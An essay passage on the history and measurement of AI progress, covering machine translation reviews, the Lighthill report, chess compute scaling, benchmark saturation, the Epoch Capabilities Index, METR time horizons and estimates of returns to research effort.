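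A 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research tested the quality of machine translation by having subjects read Russian documents in human translation, raw machine translation, and machine translation corrected by editors. In physics, readers of the raw output were 21 percent slower and understood 29 percent less than readers of the human version. Correction reduced the loss of comprehension to 13 percent in physics, but only to 23 percent in the earth sciences. Corrected machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators cost $33.

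Whether this was a poor return depends on the measure. Readers of unedited machine translations understood about 70 percent as much as readers of human translations, which is considerable for a technology that barely existed in 1950. But a customer who needs an accurate text must also pay an editor, and when ALPAC had some of the output edited as an experiment, the editing took as long as translating from scratch, so most of the progress had no commercial value.

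A more modest use of computers helped translators immediately. The West German armed forces' translation agency had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, wrote in 1964 that the field had met a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come, but thought nobody could say when researchers would acquire the basic knowledge it required. In Papert's terms, this was a theory barrier. ALPAC largely agreed, and wanted the government to fund the study of language by computer as a science. Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for it, more than the average for the previous decade.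 By the following year, as Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*, few American institutions still had translation projects. Locke (1975) still held in *Machine Translation* that computers could not predict meaning.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, commissioned a similar review of AI as a whole. It chose James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in the subject, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting or translate. Category C was the use of computer models to study the brain and nervous system, including much of psychology. Category B included hand-eye machines, general problem solvers and chess programs,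 and he called it both "building robots" and a "bridge" between the other two.

He found disappointment in all three. In automation, speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, and engineers using conventional methods were ahead in many tasks, having built an automatic landing system for aircraft with a required failure rate below one in ten million. Brain and psychological modelling had helped psychologists reject unworkable theories, but its most general models had achieved least. Robotics had done worst, since even simple hand-eye coordination had proved extremely hard. The best chess programs played at the level of an experienced club amateur.

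Like Dreyfus, Lighthill judged these results largely against researchers' hopes, and he did not compare them with the effort spent. But he singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. This multiplication of possibilities, which Papert had calculated for chess and checkers, affects any kind of search.

If a program searching for a proof can apply any of three rules at each step, it has 3 possible lines of reasoning after one step, 9 after two and 59,049 after ten.

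Lighthill was particularly concerned about the effect of adding knowledge to a program. If the added knowledge means that six rules apply at each step instead of three, the ten-step search grows from 59,049 lines to about 60 million. Without guidance, then, adding knowledge makes the program take longer to find an answer. A heuristic that discards half the options at each step brings the search back to 59,049 lines, provided it never discards the right one.

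Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but observed that they consisted of human knowledge about a particular kind of problem. His best example was Dendral, a program that infers the structure of a chemical compound from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the masses of its fragments. Dendral succeeded because it contained a great deal of detailed chemistry. If Lighthill was right, people who build symbolic programs can improve them in two ways. They can use more computing power, which deepens the search a little, or they can write down more knowledge, which they must do again for every new subject.

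The Council published the review in 1973 with comments by four other scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces these comments. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, argued that category B was basic research into how any intelligent system might work. He thought progress in expressing knowledge in programs was "accelerating rather than decelerating". Twenty years earlier, researchers had tried to recognise objects by matching pictures against templates. Newer programs could infer from the likely shape of a solid object that an edge was missing, then return to the picture to look for it. This is evidence of better ideas, but Sutherland did not relate the progress to effort, and he said he was no expert in the field.

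Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, objected that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly sided with Lighthill. He pointed out that several ideas for which AI researchers claimed credit, such as using grammar and meaning together to analyze sentences, were familiar from other fields, including machine translation.

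John McCarthy of Stanford, another founder of AI, replied separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. He still judged AI "only moderately successful", with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences. He also complained that many researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how.

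McCarthy was right that researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion, but knowing about it did not make it easier to overcome. Sutherland's more relevant reply was that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would allow programs to use large stores of knowledge. There is also some reason to doubt Lighthill's independence. According to *What is science for?*, a historical study of the episode, the Council had steered him beforehand, and he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. This weakens his verdict on basic research, but it does not change how quickly the number of possibilities in a search grows.

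### Paying with human knowledge

Expert systems, which followed Dendral, store a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, had about 500 rules. In a blind comparison published in 1979, specialists approved 65 percent of its recommendations for meningitis patients, a slightly higher share than for the best human prescriber. Hospitals never adopted the program for routine use.

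Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, had more practical success with XCON, which worked out the parts and layout needed for each customer's order. It went into use in 1980 with fewer than 1,000 rules. By the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON saved it about $40 million a year. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers reported that about half of the rules changed every year, largely because the company's products changed.

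At that rate, the engineers had to revise about 3,000 rules a year to keep the program up to date, several times as many as the original version contained. This upkeep limits what a constant effort can achieve. Suppose a team can write or revise 1,000 rules a year, and half the rules in use need revision annually. Once the program has 2,000 rules, all the team's time goes into maintenance and the program stops growing. A team ten times as large could maintain ten times as many rules if the rules did not interfere with one another. But the number of pairs of rules that might conflict grows with the square of the total, so going from 750 rules to 6,000 multiplies the number of pairs by 64.

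Cyc was an attempt to overcome the narrowness of expert systems by writing down common sense. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, hoping that a program with enough everyday knowledge could learn the rest by reading. An early estimate was that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By the late 2010s the project counted roughly 25 million rules and facts and well over 1,000 person-years of work.

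Counted this way, productivity rose from a planned 700 or so entries per person-year to about 25,000. The comparison is unfair because the later total includes simple facts as well as rules, but slow data entry was evidently not the main problem. The number of entries measures effort more than progress. The progress that mattered was learning from ordinary text, which Cyc did not do on anything like the scale Lenat had hoped for, though it did find paying customers for narrower uses. Without a long series of test scores to compare with the size of the knowledge base, one cannot tell how much each additional million entries improved Cyc's performance.

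### Paying with computing power

Chess has a far better measure of progress, the Elo rating, which depends on players' results against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. A player rated 400 points above should score ten times as much as the opponent.

In the 1970s the leading chess programs largely switched from picking out a few plausible moves to examining all legal moves to a certain depth. Alpha-beta pruning, one of the methods Michie had listed among AI's achievements, made this practical. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then considers a second move and finds a reply that would capture its queen. It can abandon the second move immediately, because the opponent's other replies cannot make that move acceptable.

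If the program examines the best moves first, pruning reduces the number of positions it must examine to roughly the square root of the total, without changing the move it chooses. With Papert's figure of 30 legal moves per position, looking one half-move (a move by one player) further then takes about five and a half times as much computation instead of 30 times. A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore lets the program look about four half-moves further.

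Around 1980, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories tested the effect of search depth by playing versions of his chess machine, Belle, against each other. The versions differed only in how far ahead they searched. Each additional half-move added very roughly 200 rating points, and less at the greatest depths he tried. The program's knowledge of chess stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of computation. It probably overstates the gain against other opponents, because the deeper version's search finds exactly what the shallower version misses.

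Together, the two figures explain why exponential increases in computation produced roughly linear gains. Each extra half-move of search multiplies the work by about the same factor and adds a similar number of points, so each doubling of computing power adds about 80 points. The work multiplies because of the structure of the game, but the regular gain in points is an observation that no theory of chess guarantees.

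The rating scale also affects how the returns look, because it is logarithmic. A program needs ever larger increases in computation to gain the same number of rating points. But each doubling of computation adds about 80 points, which multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent by about 1.6, or about two thirds of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That two-thirds figure resembles the returns parameter r, but it measures returns to computing power rather than to cumulative research.

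*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration required exponential increases in computing power. It attributes 49 to 94 percent of the improvement to computing power, depending on the domain.

Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and reached a rating of around 2,250, the level of a master. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million a second. This 1,250-fold increase was enough to search about four half-moves deeper. Kasparov's rating was close to 2,800, so each extra half-move would have needed to add about 130 points to close the gap. Thompson's results make this plausible, because the gain shrank with depth. Computing power could therefore account for most of the improvement from master to champion. But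 six games are too few to establish a rating for Deep Blue, and its designers had also spent years improving how it evaluated positions and chose which lines to search further.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) covers ratings over a much longer period. Chess programs gained around 50 points a year for four decades. Hardware appears to account for about half of this gain and better programs for the rest, although the estimates are very noisy. If computing power doubled about every two years, hardware contributed about 50 points per doubling, reasonably close to the figure from Belle.

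By this measure, progress in chess did not slow down. When Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that Greenblatt's program had reached saturation, he put it in class C, a rating of about 1,500. A program that started there and gained 50 points a year would reach 3,000 in thirty years. Forecasters were nevertheless too optimistic. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would do much better by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best program of that year.

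The steady gain in chess ratings required exponential growth in computing power. Nobody has a comparable series for programmers' time. Grace notes that even when a chess project belongs to one person, it is unclear how many hours that person spends on it or how many ideas come from other people. Chess therefore shows diminishing returns to computing power, at least when progress is measured in rating points, but we can't tell whether each hour of programming achieved less.

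The contributions of hardware and programming are also hard to separate because programmers design their methods for the machines they have. A technique that is useless on a slow computer may be excellent on a fast one. The post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment on the question.

### Other problems with exact answers

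Grace also examined the board game Go. Although Go has a much larger search tree than chess, Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (A stone is the unit of the handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one.) As in chess, about half the progress seems to have come from hardware, but each doubling of computing power added fewer Elo points than the last.

Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use programs that solve it to check circuit designs, among other things. In competitions, the performance of these programs rose by 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on the type of problem. At 10 percent a year, performance doubles in about seven years. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when certain quantities must be whole numbers, and some programs for it roughly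 doubled in speed every year on the same hardware.

The largest number that anyone had factored into primes grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. Much as in chess, linear progress accompanied exponential growth in computing power, although Grace could not determine how much of the gain came from hardware. Across the areas she surveyed, she estimated that better algorithms contributed between 50 and 100 percent as much as better hardware.

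Some of these rates are probably too high. Researchers are more likely to write about problems where progress has been fast, and Grace warns that mixed integer programming attracted attention for this reason. She also found that satisfiability programs appeared to improve much faster on test problems chosen retrospectively.

*Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 claim by President Obama's science advisers that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Their often-repeated example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Better algorithms made the solution about 43,000 times faster, and better hardware about 1,000 times. But the claim rested on progress in linear solvers alone, and *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) questions how far that progress generalises.

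Even with a generous allowance for selection, hand-designed methods kept improving for decades on problems that people could define exactly. Grace also warns that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another. For example, doubling the speed of a chess program doubles the number of positions it examines but adds only a fraction of a half-move to its depth. Her evidence therefore does not support a general conclusion that progress stagnated. It also cannot be used to calculate research productivity, because she had little information on how much work had gone into each area.

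### From rules to data

Speech and translation were harder because nobody could write down an exact definition of the problem, let alone an efficient solution. Lighthill considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". From 1971 to 1976 the American military spent about $15 million on another attempt. Its most successful program, Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words, but only in sentences that followed a restricted grammar.

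During the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM took a statistical approach to speech recognition. Their program multiplied two probabilities for each possible sentence, then chose the sentence with the highest result. The first was the probability that a speaker saying the sentence would produce the recorded sounds, which the researchers estimated from transcribed speech. The second was the probability that anyone would say the sentence at all, which they estimated by counting how often words followed one another in large collections of text. The program could then choose a common phrase over a nonsensical one that sounded the same, without a linguist writing a rule about either.

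The same group applied the method to translation in the late 1980s, using the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. From millions of sentence pairs, the program estimated how likely each French word was to correspond to each English word and how word order tended to change. Improving the translations now required more text, a better statistical model or more computing power, whereas improving a rule-based system required people to write and reconcile more rules. The Air Force had switched to a newer rule-based system, SYSTRAN, in 1970, and such systems remained in use for decades.

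Neural networks brought another large improvement, in speech from about 2010 and in translation a few years later. When Google replaced its statistical translation system with a neural one in 2016, it reported about 60 percent fewer errors on several major language pairs, as judged by human raters. ALPAC was right about the immediate prospects in 1966, since machine translation of general text did not become widely useful for decades. But Yngve was right that it would eventually come. A different method overcame the semantic barrier without anyone writing down the knowledge he thought was missing, which further spending on handwritten rules might never have achieved.

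This history also shows why usefulness may improve faster than accuracy. Grace observes that raising a translation program's accuracy by one percentage point arguably adds more to its usefulness at about 90 percent than at 30 percent. ALPAC's readers had to wait, or pay for an editor, because the programs of their time were not accurate enough to be useful without editing.

### How Simon's predictions came true

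Simon had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would have proved an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records. Deep Blue's method was largely symbolic, combining search on special-purpose chips with a scoring function designed by people. But it considered billions of possibilities before a move, which no human player could do. It was an engineering success that added little to the theory of human thinking, which Simon had hoped such programs would also advance. Work on automation and work on the mind had separated in chess, as Lighthill had predicted in 1972 that they would generally within twenty-five years.

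Machine learning came to chess later. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing against itself and beat the strongest conventional program of the time. Today's leading chess programs combine fast search with neural networks that evaluate positions.

The theorem prediction has no equally clear date, because mathematicians may disagree about which theorems are important. The best early candidate is the Robbins conjecture, which states that three short equations suffice to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians had tried to settle it since the 1930s. In October 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after running for about eight days. EQP was a symbolic program that searched through consequences of the equations and used heuristics to limit the combinatorial explosion. By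 2026 neural language models were also proving new theorems, and they often wrote the proofs in a formal language so that a symbolic program could check every step.

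## How progress in artificial intelligence is measured

Ratings of chess programs span half a century because the game has stayed the same and programs can always play one another. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, write software, answer examination questions and prove theorems, and no single contest covers all these tasks. Researchers therefore measure the models' progress in several ways, and over the same few years some measures show it slowing down while others show it speeding up.

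### Scores near the maximum

The simplest measure is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. For several years the usual benchmark for language models was MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses MMLU scores to argue that AI research has diminishing returns. By his figures, the yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion. Each billion dollars therefore bought about 21 times less improvement in 2025 than in 2021. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI systems at an accelerating rate.

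The gains had to shrink, however fast the models were improving, because a score that is already 90 percent can rise by only 10 points. Test designers often correct for this ceiling effect by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 66 percent has 0.66, 90 percent has 2.20 and 93.6 percent has 2.68. The correction gives more weight to points gained near the top, where the remaining questions are mostly hard.

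Suppose the best model's score rose from 50 to 66 percent in 2021 and from 90 to 93.6 percent in 2025. The table gives five measures of each gain.

| Measure of the step | 50% to 66% | 90% to 93.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16 | 3.6 |
| Log-odds | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Log-odds, allowing for lucky guesses | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds, if 5% of the answer keys are wrong | 0.72 | 1.31 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 32% | 36% |

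The later step is less than a quarter of the earlier one in percentage points, but about three quarters of it in log-odds. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and allowing for this makes the earlier step larger. Allowing for errors in the answer key has the opposite effect. If 5 percent of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfect model scores 95 percent, and the later step covers most of the remaining distance to that score.

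The starting points also matter, but mainly near the top of the scale. If the earlier step starts lower, at 44 percent, about what the best model scored in 2020, its gain in log-odds barely changes. The later step's gain falls to 0.40 if it starts at 88 percent and rises to 0.64 if it starts at 92 percent. MMLU scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to whether progress that year was slower or faster than in 2021.

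Even with the log-odds correction, productivity per dollar still falls more than sixfold, mostly because spending rose nearly fivefold. As with computer chips, steady progress and rising effort are enough to produce such a fall. The spending figures come mostly from firms that track investment in AI companies, and little of that investment went into raising MMLU scores.

El Louadi's second graph shows the prediction error of AI models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of acceleration. But he calculated the line from the growth of computing power, using a known statistical relation between computing power and error, so it could not have shown an acceleration caused by better methods.

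Accuracy also does not measure the resources, such as time, that a model uses to reach a correct answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the company's new model scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. Tracking accuracy alone would show the gain of about seven points but not that the time per task had nearly halved.

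### How quickly tests wear out

MMLU stayed useful for longer than most benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that top scores get too close to the maximum to be informative.

FrontierMath's hardest tier is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI reported 98 percent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected errors across the benchmark and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions by subject experts, has remained hard for models somewhat longer. The best models scored below 10 percent in early 2025. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude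 Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a score of 53.3 percent.

Making questions harder is not enough to keep a test useful as models improve. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares two ways of writing a thousand-question test. If the questions are all about equally difficult, the test distinguishes well between models near that level but hardly at all between others. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers a greater range of models, but its results are noisier because few questions suit any one model.

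Studying returns to effort over ten years requires a measure that can distinguish between models at both the start and the end of that period. The models of 2020 would have scored close to zero on FrontierMath, and those of 2026 all score close to the maximum on MMLU. Researchers therefore have to combine several tests or use a scale without a maximum.

### Ratings and savings in computing power

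Elo ratings, which are used in chess, have no maximum. Some evaluators now rate language models in a similar way, by having judges compare two models' work on the same task. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so percentage changes in a rating are meaningless. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was rated 1,932 for office and professional work, up 2.2 percent from its predecessor's 1,890. If every rating were 1,000 points higher, the same 42-point lead would be an increase of 1.5 percent. On either scale, judges should prefer the new model's work about 56 percent of the time.

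The headline of the same article says that Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance. The 5.7 percent figure comes from an index that averages ten tests, a different scale with some of the same problems. It may help a customer choose between two products, but it can't show that AI research has diminishing returns.

Another approach is to fix a level of performance and measure how much computing power it takes to reach it. Algorithmic progress is the fall in that amount over time. If researchers needed 90 units of computing to train a model to a given score one year and 30 units the next, algorithms improved threefold. This quantity has a true zero, so its growth rate is meaningful, and economists' formulas for research returns can use it directly. However, it covers only what older methods could also have done with enough computing power, so it is of little use for measuring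 abilities that no earlier model had. The rate of progress may also differ from one test or score to another.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical idea, which comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams need comparable marks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

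expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points. The slope α (alpha) reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the model should score 50 percent. The formula makes the log-odds of a score equal to α(C − D), so the index corrects every benchmark for ceiling effects. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, using models that took both an old test and a new one to place the two tests on the same scale.

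The slopes also help explain why some tests stop being useful sooner than others. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it needs about 35. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best models would make that improvement in eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

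That rate is a sign of acceleration. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* applied statistical tests to four measures of progress, and the index was among those that showed a break in the trend.

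The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 155.1 at the end of 2025. It rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, the year in which El Louadi's MMLU gain was down to 3.6 percentage points. The smaller gain in 2025 isn't enough to show a slowdown, because the score for GPT-4, the starting point for 2024, is uncertain by about five points either way. These gains can't be compared with progress in 2021 because the index begins in 2023. Epoch explains in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that scores for earlier models are too sparse to be reliable.

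In late 2026 the record is 174, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data. Epoch's September trend line pointed to about 169 for early December, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 165 to 175. Progress has evidently not fallen below the trend, but the comparison is rough because Epoch adopted a new statistical method in November, and GPT-4's score in Globaia's series is 122 instead of 126.

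Revisions like this affect every combined index. Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 64.9 points in June 2026. In September, after the index was revised, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its successor, Fable 5.1, a score of 53. On the revised index, GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces an earlier assessment in which Artificial Analysis described the two models' performance on the index as "similar".

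A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Specialised models may score poorly despite being very good in their own field. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises their ECI scores without a matching gain in ability.

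### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to understand because it is based on how long tasks take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives the AI system six attempts at each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

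A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unsupervised, since the model usually finishes much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, not its chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

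*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. METR's initial estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon thus more than doubled in seven months, during a year when MMLU scores rose by only a few points.

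Later estimates show faster growth. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger set of tasks. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that this changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For the period since 2024, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

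The latest model on METR's list is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026 with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the set of tasks limits how high METR can measure it. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its estimated 50 percent time horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's published record therefore can't show whether the trend has continued since the spring of 2026.

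The uncertainty was already large before that. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and warns against treating a lead of 10 or 20 percent as meaningful. Modelling choices matter less. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50 percent horizon by 10 to 15 percent.

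*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had reached, and that the topics of these tasks are public. A developer could therefore raise its result by training on similar problems, even by accident. This is a good reason to doubt the figure for any one model, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, which extends over six years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also grew exponentially in other domains, such as self-driving and computer use, though their lengths differed by orders of magnitude between domains.

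METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can check the results, and the tasks don't require knowing a project's history or persuading a colleague. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks did.

### One trend on two scales

Epoch AI notes that when it launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's estimate for the period since 2023. This agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not fully independent, because both depend heavily on programming and similar technical problems and convert success rates using the same kind of curve.

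The correspondence also shows that whether returns diminish may depend on the scale used. Suppose that each doubling of computing power doubles the horizon and adds 5 ECI points. Models trained with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computing power then have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Each additional unit adds one hour, so returns are constant. The same models score 150, 155, 160 and 165 on the ECI. Each 5-point gain takes twice as much additional computing power as the one before, so returns diminish steeply.

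The choice between the two descriptions depends on how much longer tasks are worth, and neither Epoch nor METR claims to measure value. The horizon is the better guide if an eight-hour task is worth eight times as much as a one-hour task, while the index is better if each doubling of task length adds about the same value.

The index also has an arbitrary zero, which affects any calculation of research productivity based on it. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. From a base of 130, a gain of 14 points a year is 11 percent growth. Had Epoch chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same progress would be 47 percent growth. A sensible calculation therefore has to treat index points as steps on a logarithmic scale, like doublings, and not convert them to percentage growth.

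### Counting the effort

Effort is just as hard to count. The number of people publishing AI papers is the closest equivalent to the number of researchers in the economists' formula, but a student with one paper counts as much as the head of a large team. This measure also misses people in companies that publish little, and those companies build most of the leading models.

The number of papers has become a worse measure since researchers began writing with AI. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who used language models published between 23.7 and 89.3 percent more, depending on their field and background. If a fixed number of people each write 50 percent more papers and make the same discoveries as before, measuring effort by papers shows effort up by half and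 research productivity down by a third, even though the research has not become harder. The number of papers is also an unreliable measure of output, because measures of novelty and breakthroughs have not risen with publications.

Spending and computing power grow much faster than any plausible count of people. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. These rates partly reflect the rise of individual companies, as Intel's 347-fold increase in research did, and the spending probably includes computing used to serve customers. The growth rate of computing capacity also depends on how it is measured. Over one year, capacity grew 2.6-fold when Epoch counted basic arithmetic operations, and 4.6-fold by an index of how well the hardware runs AI agents.

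The next table shows the number of times the time horizon doubles in a year, divided by the number of times effort doubles. The 20 percent growth in researchers is only an illustration, and the spending figures cover different periods.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Return if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Return if it doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (illustrative) | 1.2-fold | 6.5 | 10.6 |
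| Investment in AI, from El Louadi | 1.5-fold | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The highest return is more than twelve times the lowest, although every row describes the same AI systems. Most of this range comes from the choice of effort measure. Research needs both people and computers, so a fair measure would combine the two, but the weights are uncertain. If computing grows fourfold a year and the number of researchers grows by 20 percent, then with equal weights effort grows about 2.2-fold a year, and the return at the faster doubling time is 2.5. The return is 1.5 if computing has nine tenths of the weight, and 6.4 if people have nine tenths.

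Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider the extreme case in which only computing limits progress. They estimate how much computing OpenAI used for research and training between 2018 and 2025, excluding what it used to serve customers. This computing grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which makes the return about 1. If only computing limits progress, halving its growth rate would halve that of the horizon. Under OpenAI's projections of slower growth in computing, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

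That return of 1 combines two effects of computing on the horizon. Developers use some computing to train larger models, which improves performance even without new ideas. They use the rest for experiments that lead to better algorithms, and the returns parameter r concerns only this second effect. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, the overall return equals (1 + r) multiplied by the direct effect of more training. An overall return of 1 could therefore mean that r is 1 and doubling the computing used for training lengthens the horizon by 41 percent, or that r is 3 and the same doubling lengthens it by only 19 percent.

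## Returns to research effort in machine learning

Estimating r for machine learning requires two growth rates, one for the quality of the methods and one for the work that went into finding them. For chips, economists could get the growth in quality from transistor counts and the growth in work from company accounts. Machine learning has no comparable records, so researchers have to infer both rates. Their best guesses for r range from about 0.5 to about 4.

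### Besiroglu's count of authors

Tamay Besiroglu made an early attempt to measure returns to research effort in machine learning in his 2020 master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* He used 93 benchmarks from computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. He measured effort by counting the different people who had published on each topic in journals and preprints, according to What's New Under the Sun. In computer vision, which had 56 measures of progress, the number of authors rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up. He found the same pattern in the other two areas.

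Research productivity in computer vision therefore fell by about 90%. As with chips, such a fall mostly reflects the growth of the field and doesn't determine r. Scores with a maximum can't be used to estimate r either.

The number of authors is also a doubtful measure of the effort that went into these benchmarks. Clancy's reply to such doubts about chips is weaker here, because many of the new authors were applying known methods to images such as medical scans and satellite pictures, and had no reason to care about the record on a standard set of photographs. Still, the share of authors working toward the benchmarks would have to have fallen by 90% to explain the whole decline.

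### How fast the methods improve

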